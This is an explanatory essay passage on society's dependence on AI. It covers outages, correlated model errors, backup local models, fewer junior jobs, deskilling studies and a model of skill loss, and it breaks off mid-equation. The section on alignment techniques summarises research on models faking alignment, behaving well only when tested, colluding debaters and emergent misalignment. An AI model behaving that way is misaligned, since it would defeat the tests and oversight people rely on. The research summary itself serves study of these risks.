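Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with programmers in other European countries before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet censorship, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than managing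 without it.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same researchers, reached a rather different result using daily measures of the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on wrong answers that an expert would have rejected at once. If so, losing an unreliable tool helped them somewhat, but losing the much better tools that programmers use now might not.

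Italy's ban on ChatGPT shows little about what would happen after years of delegation. ChatGPT was only about four months old, so nearly every programmer had learned to work without it. They could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Some Italians complained that ChatGPT had become essential to their daily routine, but people can recover from a disrupted routine much more easily than from the loss of a skill.

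More recently, Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied ordinary ChatGPT outages in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* They found that investors traded fewer shares during the outages, particularly in companies that had just published news. Some investors apparently put off trading when they could have read the news themselves. Waiting would be sensible during a short outage, so the drop in trading is weak evidence of whether they had forgotten how to read a company's announcement.

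### When models make the same mistake

A firm may use two models from different companies so that one catches the other's errors. This works well only if the models tend to be wrong about different things.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using results for more than 350 models from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

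Models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Buying the two best models may therefore provide a weaker check than buying two mediocre ones, although the best models also make fewer mistakes.

The difference this makes can be large. Suppose that an accounts department has one model read each invoice and another check it, and that a person looks at an invoice only if the models disagree. Each model misreads 10 per cent of invoices, and there are three equally likely ways to misread one. If the models' errors are unrelated, they will make the same mistake on

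0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.003

of the invoices, or about 3 in every 1,000. Now suppose that whenever the first model is wrong, the second is wrong half of the time, and that they then agree in 60 per cent of cases. The share becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03,

or 30 in every 1,000. The department misses nine times as many errors, although neither model is any less accurate than before. The half is an assumption, and the 60 per cent comes from exam-style questions, so real invoices could give quite different results.

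Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for this. In simplified form, their measure is

κ = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*),

where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-choice questions should agree on about 65 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is about 0.42. If they agree no more than expected, it is 0. The full version also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

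Goel and colleagues grouped models from a public leaderboard by ability and found that the more capable models were more similar to one another. The models varied in size, developer and architecture. The trend appeared on two sets of test questions, and on one of them it did not depend on any particular subject. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A company that uses AI to check the work of other AI could therefore overlook the errors its models share.

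Both studies are from the first half of 2025, and models have changed a great deal since then. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are nearly right and a good model will tend to choose those. People fall for the same trick questions too, so a fair comparison would be between two models and two people with the same training, such as experienced accountants. Neither study shows that the models would share more errors.

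To harm many sectors at once, a shared mistake also has to involve something they all do. If several models misread the same kind of invoice, that would not stop power stations from running. It would be more serious if the models all tended to write the same security weakness into software, because hospitals, banks and power companies might all install that software before anyone noticed the flaw. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how a common weakness in widely used models could lead many financial firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. Each firm's records could look normal until the loans went bad.

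### A flaw that makes people distrust every model

The most serious reason to switch off AI might be that people could no longer trust it. Developers use various techniques to align models with what people intend. If every company used similar techniques and researchers found that these failed in some important way, doubts about one model would extend to the rest.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers how likely alignment techniques are to fail together. Developers often defend using several imperfect techniques by comparing them to layers of safety equipment in a nuclear power station, where a later layer may hold if an earlier one fails. In the paper's example, ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and any one that works is enough for safety. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion.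 If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10 per cent, and a single technique with a 1 per cent chance of failure would be safer than all ten.

Even a partly shared weakness can matter more than the number of techniques. If each technique still fails 10 per cent of the time, but half of those failures come from one condition that defeats every technique, the chance of all of them failing at once is just over 5 per cent. Adding another ten techniques with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

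Dung and Mai compare seven AI alignment techniques with seven conditions in which they might fail. The three that best fit current training methods share most of their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the second, another AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if AI suddenly became much more capable, or if a model learned early in training to pretend to share human aims. They could also fail if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it, or if a model behaved well in training but not in unfamiliar situations.

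Another shared weakness is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave in many other ways. In the experiments that Dung and Mai cite, models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects.

Some combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and one may expose the other's lies. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss, while representation engineering would still work if the two debaters secretly cooperated. Both could fail if the model applied what it learned in training badly in new situations, a weakness shared by six of the seven techniques.

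The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. Developers have little commercial reason to build it, because it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might build it instead. They also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve, in case the usual ones stop working. Developers could rebuild from such a method, but they would need to have practised it before they depended on it.

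This analysis is exploratory. The researchers judged whether each technique was vulnerable by argument, without experiments, and they acknowledge their uncertainty. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and to cooperation between models. They compare techniques, not the finished models that companies sell. But if several companies train their models in similar ways, it is reasonable to worry that one discovery could cast doubt on many products.

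How far the distrust would spread depends on what went wrong. If only one model had cheated at its work, customers such as hospitals could compare test results and switch to another model without giving up AI. But if researchers showed that the tests could not detect a dangerous kind of deception, good results would no longer reassure anyone, because a model pretending to be aligned would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

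### Keeping a model on one's own machines

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without relying on its maker. A firm that keeps such a model on its own computers can keep using it when a supplier or cloud company is down. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* ("Three Hours Without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok"), considers this the most independent kind of backup and thinks a fairly modest model is enough for completing code, summarising documents, drafting software tests and most other everyday work. Docker's *The GPT-5 Launch Broke the AI Internet* likewise suggests local models for routine questions and cloud models for complex reasoning, though Docker sells software for running programs locally and could benefit from this advice.

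The hardware depends mainly on the size of the model. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that its developers adjust in training, and a computer has to hold them in memory. The amount needed is roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Firms often compress the parameters to four bits each, which usually makes the model slightly worse. The requirements are then approximately as follows:

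| Parameters | Memory for the model | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A recent laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation with a lot of graphics memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several specialised chips |

The computer also needs memory for the text it is working on, and much more if hundreds of employees use the model at once. A small office could keep a useful backup model on equipment it already has. A large bank that wanted to replace a leading cloud model for all its staff would need to buy and maintain servers that might sit idle most of the year.

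Firms would have to prepare before the outage. Cornelißen recommends they try the backup at least once and set up their software so that they can change models without rewriting it. With the right settings the switch takes minutes, but a firm that has to alter and reinstall its software may lose half a day. He also suggests working out which jobs would stop without AI and which would merely become unpleasant. He does not think three hours of downtime justify rebuilding a company's systems, since hosted models are more capable, cheaper to start with and nearly always available.

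After a longer failure, firms without machines that can run a local model would all try to buy them at the same time. Aircraft makers had the same trouble with machine tools in 1941, when they had plenty of knowledge but not enough equipment. A local model also needs electricity, and many of its uses depend on working networks, so it could not help a shop whose payments provider had stopped.

Local models are less help against shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their sample included many open-weight models, so a local model may well repeat the error its owner is using it to catch. An older or less capable model might make different mistakes, but it would probably make more of them.

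Downloaded models help least if people have lost trust in AI altogether. Their developers probably used the same alignment techniques as everyone else, and running a model on a firm's own computers does not change how it learned to behave. The firm does gain some control, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw its copy, and researchers can examine the model closely. But this also prevents a developer who finds a flaw from recalling every copy.

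An old model may be too weak to do much harm. Dung and Mai point out that the AI of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but it also could not do most of what people now want from AI. A firm that had stopped trusting a strong model with its accounts might reasonably let a weak one sort its post, but it would still need someone who knew how to do the accounts.

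## First jobs and AI tutors: who will teach the next practitioners

An accountant who can take over when an AI fails probably learned the job as a junior, doing routine bookkeeping for someone more experienced. AI can now do much of that bookkeeping. A firm that stops hiring juniors may still have plenty of capable accountants for years, but nobody will be learning from them, and once they retire the firm will have nobody left to do the work or teach it.

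### Paying for training with routine work

Beginners in law, medicine and finance learn much of their trade by doing simple tasks for senior people and seeing what happens to the results. A junior banker might fill in a financial model, then watch a partner spot an anomaly that the standard checks missed. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide describes beginners as trading their labour for some of senior people's limited time.

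A beginner would struggle to borrow against her future earnings to buy a place with the best mentor. Tacit knowledge is so hard to describe that a lender cannot easily check what she has learned, and the lender cannot repossess it if she fails to pay. Without savings, she can only offer to work unpaid, or for very long hours at modest pay. Junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week. Even so, the most sought-after firms turn away most applicants, and McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent. Some of those rejected were presumably unsuitable, but many would probably have accepted worse terms to get in.

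Beginners seem to gain from working near experienced people. Ide cites a study of a large American company that closed some offices and later called its staff back. Younger engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code.

### When machines take over the beginners' tasks

In Ide's model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert runs one project of *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of them, and the expert hires *N* − *I* novices for the rest. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

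Every working expert needs more than one novice, but the two generations are the same size, so there are not enough novices for all the experts. The least skilled experts get none, and their methods die out with them. The best experts each pass their skill to several people. Skill therefore rises from one generation to the next, and in the long run output grows each period by a factor of

1 + *g* = (*N* − *I*)^θ,

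where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

Now suppose that machines become able to do a further Δ of the tasks. After *t* periods, output as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been is

(*m*/*h*)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(*N* − *I*))^(−(1−θ)) × (1 − Δ/(*N* − *I*))^(θ*t*),

where *m* is the productivity of machines and *h* that of novices. The (*m*/*h*)^Δ term is the gain from using machines that do the tasks better than novices did. The middle term is a gain too, because novices whom the top experts no longer need go to less skilled experts, who can then start projects of their own. The last term shrinks with each generation. The novices who moved have learned from worse teachers, and they become worse teachers themselves.

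In Ide's numerical example, machines are twice as productive as novices, θ is 0.5, and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. If output without the new automation starts at 100, the model gives:

| Periods after the change | Output without new automation | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

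The discount rate in the example implies that a period lasts about ten years, so the gain disappears after roughly thirty. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real economy. But the example shows why a government that judged automation by its first decade could miss the loss entirely.

Employment figures would not show the problem either, because every novice in the example still has a job. No one loses a skill, but skills improve more slowly than they otherwise would. With further automation, the model comes closer to a real loss of teaching. Once experts need only one novice each, long-run growth stops, and if they need fewer than one, some novices never find anyone to learn from.

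The best experts may automate too much because wages cannot fall below zero. Their novices already work for nothing, so these experts cannot charge more for a training place, even if it is worth more to the novice and the people she would later train. When they replace her with a machine, they ignore part of that value. Ide shows that the total income of present and future generations can fall as a result, if people give enough weight to the future. He suggests subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, public support for training like medical residencies, or taxes on some kinds of entry-level automation.

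AI could also have the opposite effect, by giving the best experts time to train more people. Suppose an expert has ten days, and needs one day to supervise a task done by a novice but only a quarter of a day for one done by a machine. If a project has four tasks, all done by novices, she can run two and a half projects and train ten people. If a machine takes over one of the tasks, a project takes 3.25 days of her time, so she can run about three. But she trains only about nine people, because each project has three novices and she spends some of her time supervising machines. If the machine also made the rest of the project easier to supervise, so that each project took her two days, she could run five projects and train fifteen people.

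New technology can create work for beginners too. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to tidy and formulas to check. Automating a task that teaches beginners nothing doesn't harm their training. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like experts replacing novices than experts training more of them, although nobody has yet tracked where the displaced novices went.

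### A tipping point in shared knowledge

People also learn from what strangers have written. When a programmer tracks down a rare bug, she fixes her own system and may post an explanation online, which mostly benefits other people. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she has no reason to investigate it, so she never writes the explanation.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this problem. People need general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. The AI in the basic model supplies only the second kind. A community's stock of general knowledge, *X*, changes according to

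1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *E*ₜ) + Σ²,

where *E* is what people add by learning and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Knowledge declines without new learning because it goes out of date. For example, if *X* is 1 and Σ² is 0.25, a period in which nobody learns anything reduces *X* to 0.8, and a second reduces it to 0.67. To keep it at 1, people have to add 0.33 every period.

People in the model learn more when general knowledge is plentiful, because it makes their own investigations more useful, and less when AI gives them accurate advice. The long-run outcome depends on how sharply they cut back their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 per cent, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which better AI lowers. If effort falls by more than 4 per cent, there is a tipping point above which a community's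 knowledge returns to a high level and below which it slides towards zero.

More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much there was at the start. The high level stays well above zero until AI reaches that accuracy, then disappears, so a community could have a good deal of general knowledge shortly before it began to lose all of it.

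The model's results are more hopeful if people lose the AI, because they then have a reason to learn again. The tipping point also falls, so a community that still had enough general knowledge would recover by itself. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a policy that uses this effect. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, it first rebuilds public knowledge through a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised advice, then permanently limits how accurate such AI may be. In the model, though, people can use public knowledge as soon as they make the effort, without the teacher or years of practice that a surgeon would need.

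*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds. It is therefore unknown whether any real profession is on the dangerous side of the 4 per cent line. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that medicine may be safer than most, because compulsory training keeps doctors' learning above a minimum.

The critique also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension of the model, where some knowledge survives a collapse because AI keeps producing it. If the AI then failed, that knowledge would be of little help unless people had learned to use it.

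Another objection is that each generation in the model lives for one period and never meets the next. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations would change the model's stability results. This seems right for most professions, where older members can preserve knowledge for decades after their juniors stop seeking it out. But they can pass it on only if employers keep hiring people to learn it.

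So far the evidence for this kind of erosion comes mainly from websites. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The fall is a loss to anyone who would have read those answers, but it does not measure how much programmers know.

### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

American payroll records provide the most detailed evidence that first jobs are becoming scarcer in some occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations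 and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers in exposed occupations were therefore at

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of the level they would have reached if they had kept pace, a gap of 19 per cent. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew.

Firms opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing those they had. That is worse for the supply of future teachers, because someone who loses a job after three years has at least learned some of the work. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to help them work.

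In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that employment of young people fell in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge, while employment of experienced people grew in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If AI is the cause, employers want more people with tacit knowledge but are hiring fewer of the young people who would otherwise have acquired it.

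It is not certain that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for differences in education between occupations, and some trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records, which include few very small firms, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the paper, called the diagnosis flawed. But the gap remains after excluding technology firms and allowing for remote work and higher interest rates, and it has kept widening since interest rates peaked.

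Evidence from other countries is mixed. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. Ide cites a study of Brazil in which AI seems to have displaced younger workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production jobs. He also cites research that found chatbots had spread widely in Denmark with little measurable effect on earnings.

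Even the American gap would empty a profession very slowly. Suppose that people work for forty years and that each year's intake is 19 per cent smaller than it used to be. After ten years the profession would have shrunk by

0.19 × 10/40 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. If hiring stopped altogether, a quarter of the profession would have gone after ten years and half after twenty. The remaining half would all have at least twenty years' experience, so they could be excellent teachers if they had kept in practice.

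Employers might not notice the decline in expertise in time to respond. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could happen: managers see an AI produce good work, conclude that it has replaced the underlying ability, and stop recruiting. The loss becomes clear only when something breaks that the AI cannot fix. The essay is conceptual and has no new data, but it fits the employment figures well enough to be worth testing.

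### Whether people learn less or lose skills

Hiring figures don't measure whether people who get jobs still learn from them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a related question with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four ninety-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

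Pupils were randomly divided into three groups to practise on problems, then took an exam without help. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the third had a version that Knowledge at Wharton describes as including teachers' input and giving hints instead of answers. Both chatbots greatly improved the pupils' practice work. But an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than those who had never had AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. The researchers think pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

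Adults can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67 per cent. People who asked the AI to explain things scored higher than those who just had it write the code.

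Both experiments tested people within hours of using AI. They show that people learned less than they might have, but neither measured whether anyone lost a skill they already had. Studies of colonoscopy come closer to measuring this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen.

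*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of about a fifth. But the researchers did not randomly choose when each doctor would start using AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre in Britain that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

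A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 27.2 per cent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

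The Norwegian trial was large enough to cast doubt on a loss as big as the Polish one. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent after adjustment for other factors (margin of error 11 to 47 per cent). In Norway, experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth fell by 7 per cent, with a margin of error from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Both results are compatible with a modest loss, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

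While they had AI, the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors raised their detection rate for growths from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. Afterwards it was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the starting rate once Pedersen and colleagues had allowed for differences between the doctors. AI seems to have helped them without teaching them anything lasting. This result is less secure because three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

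None of these studies has shown a lasting loss. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, and nobody has reported whether they would have recovered after a few weeks without it. The Norwegian trial tested people for months after removing the AI and found no loss. But in both countries the doctors still handled the camera and looked at the screen themselves. They were using AI without delegating the procedure to it, so the results provide little evidence about a doctor who has not done a colonoscopy for ten years.

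### AI tutors in place of lost teachers

AI might teach beginners if experienced people are too few or too busy to do so. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment, 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 per cent and those without help by less than 2 per cent. ChatGPT's hints produced larger gains than the human tutors' hints in all four topics, but these differences could have been due to chance.

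AI may also help people learn practical skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first learned colonoscopy with AI later did better when working independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in their talent or their teachers could explain the result.

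An AI tutor is no help to people who have lost AI. After an ordinary outage, though, they might still have a model on their own computers, and it would not have to be very good. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis of many earlier studies, found no significant difference between the effects of older and newer versions of ChatGPT on students' learning. One likely reason is that coursework rarely needs the newer versions' extra ability. A model that runs on a laptop could perhaps teach accounting to people who had forgotten it. But if people had switched AI off because they no longer trusted it, they would hardly want it to train new surgeons or network engineers.

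Some things would be hard to learn even from a trustworthy AI tutor. University courses and school mathematics consist mostly of knowledge that someone has already written down, but a trainee who needs to learn how a machine sounds just before it fails has to be near the machine, preferably with someone who has heard it before. Ide raises the possibility that AI could pass on some tacit knowledge by giving novices many examples and guidance whenever they want it. If so, it would remove the main bottleneck in his model, experts' time.

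AI tutors look much more useful before a failure than after one. People who have learned a skill keep it after the AI stops, at least for a while. Tutors could also teach far more people than human experts have time to teach, including people needed only as a reserve. In Cambodia, a few thousand surviving teachers had to rebuild the schools with help from almost anyone who could read. A country that had used AI to teach much of its population several skills would start rebuilding with many more people who could pass them on.

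Those people would still need a reason to learn work that AI was doing for them, and somewhere to practise it afterwards. Employers have little reason to provide either while the AI works. A government could pay for regular periods of unaided work, or require them in critical jobs, and experienced staff could use those periods to train beginners. It should also have the tutors built early, because a tutor for running a power station will need input from people who have run one, just as the guided tutor in the Turkish experiment relied on input from teachers.

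## A mathematical model of skill loss and relearning

A government that required periods of work without AI would have to decide how much is enough. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026), three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, try to calculate this with a model of how skill changes as people hand more work to AI. They find that one day a week without AI would nearly double the skill people keep. They also conclude that a society that lost nearly all of a skill might need centuries to recover it, but their equations give much shorter times under other reasonable assumptions.

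### How the equations work

The model follows two quantities between 0 and 1. *H* is people's skill at some kind of work, where 1 is full competence, and *D* is the share of the work that they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, and α sets its overall speed. The factor *H* + ε makes learning faster for people who already know something, 1 − *H* slows it as they approach mastery, and 1 − *D* limits it to work they still do themselves. The small constant ε stands for whatever would let people with no skill begin again, such as schools or training courses. Park and colleagues usually set it at 0.01. The second part is forgetting, which has a speed set by β and increases with delegation.

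In the simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03 per time step. Someone with 80 per cent of full skill gains about half a percentage point per step if she delegates a tenth of the work, and loses about 0.8 points if she delegates half.

Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

*K* is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second part is social pressure, which has strength δ and grows with *D̄*, the average share people delegate. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) keeps delegation between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

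The two equations form a loop, because people who lose skill fall further behind the AI and so delegate more. As long as *K* is below 1, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. Which one people reach depends on where they start. Acemoglu and colleagues also found a tipping point, in shared knowledge.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a separate model that has the same two outcomes and helps explain them. If people delegate a fixed share of their work, skill settles at the same level regardless of where it started. The second outcome appears only when people delegate more in response to how well the AI performs. In that case, better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely and makes delegation look successful for longer.

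### Skill levels as AI improves

To see how skill depends on AI capability, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each value of *K*. The simulated people started with about 80 per cent of full skill and delegated about a tenth of their work. The AI could do 70 per cent of their tasks.

| AI capability, *K* | Average skill at the end, *H* |
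|---|---|
| Just under 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Most of the skill disappears as *K* rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after the result in ecology that more food for prey can destabilise both the prey and their predators. They put the threshold at about 0.85, and it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the model's other parameters.

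The threshold probably also depends on how skilled people are at the start. People who start at 0.80 are slightly worse than AI at 0.85, so they have a reason to delegate from the first step. In the equations without random variation, people who start with 95 per cent of full skill and delegate 2 per cent of their work keep nearly all their skill even when *K* is 0.9. A profession that trained its members thoroughly before giving them AI might therefore be safer than the table suggests.

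*K* is also hard to estimate for a real AI. Park and colleagues divide AI scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores, which gives an average of 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Today's leading models would probably score close to 1. If exam results were a good measure of *K*, most office skills should already be heading for collapse, yet few American firms have handed more than a small number of tasks to AI. Park and colleagues treat the test scores as upper limits because AI may do worse at real work than in exams.

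They also acknowledge that they have little evidence for the threshold. They set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single published result, including the Turkish mathematics experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study. One result cannot show whether skill declines gradually or suddenly collapses. Park and colleagues therefore call the threshold a hypothesis, and propose testing whether skill drops sharply as AI improves and whether it fails to return when people lose the AI.

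Researchers would first have to agree on how to measure the loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes the evidence for deskilling as "nascent". It proposes comparing people's unaided decisions after a period of AI help with the decisions they would have made if they had never had that help. Repeating that comparison over several years could reveal a threshold if there is one.

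The equations also predict 46 to 152 per cent more loss of skill than the simulation, because they assume that everyone is identical, whereas in the simulation some people adopt AI less and keep the average up. These people might matter more for rebuilding than the average does. An average skill of 0.162 could mean that everybody has kept about a sixth of their skill or that one person in six has kept all of it. In the second case, the people who kept their skill could start teaching the others at once, but the model doesn't include teaching.

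### Requiring some work without AI

With *K* at 0.9, Park and colleagues tested a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. Average skill ended at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305, or 92 per cent higher, when the share was 20 per cent, equivalent to one day in a five-day week. People still lost most of their skill at that share, although the paper's introduction describes the rule as preserving the majority of it. Only the strictest version, which set the share at 40 per cent, kept average skill above half, at 0.528.

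A simple calculation shows why one day a week does so little. If people always delegate a share *D* and ε is small enough to ignore, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance, at

*H* = 1 − β*D*/[α(1 − *D*)],

or at zero if this is negative. With the simulation's learning and forgetting rates, people who delegate 30 per cent of their work keep about 74 per cent of full skill, and people who delegate half keep 40 per cent. Anyone who delegates more than 62.5 per cent eventually loses nearly everything. The simulated people did better than this under the 20 per cent rule, probably because there were some tasks the AI could not do and they went on practising those.

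How much skill people keep depends heavily on β, the rate at which they forget. If β were a third as large, people who delegated half of their work would keep 80 per cent of their skill. Rules about unaided practice should therefore differ between jobs, but nobody has measured β well enough in most jobs to say by how much. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

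AI failures have a similar effect in the model, because they force people to practise. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346. Real AI services fail far less often, and a failure can come at a dangerous moment, so planned practice would be a better way to get the same benefit.

### Moving to another skill

People who hand one task to AI may use the time to get better at another. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of the model that has two skills and a fixed amount of time to practise them.

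If AI takes over the first skill and people do nothing with the time they save, they lose that skill and keep the second. If they spend all the saved time on the second skill, their average across the two rises slightly. But this gain is possible only while AI is good at the first skill and weak at the second. Once AI is good at both, people lose both, however they divide their time.

The model covers both Mill's workers, who could take up another trade, and the people Kulveit and colleagues describe, who have no other trade to move to. But a higher average skill level can be misleading, because a town whose electricians have all become excellent designers may have more skill overall and still be unable to repair its power lines.

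### How long relearning takes

Park and colleagues write that after losing nearly all of a skill, people could not regain it on any practical timescale even if the AI were gone. Their first equation allows a direct test. If people delegate nothing, *D* is 0 and the forgetting term disappears, leaving

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*).

Starting from no skill at all, the time needed to reach half of full skill is then

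*T* = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)].

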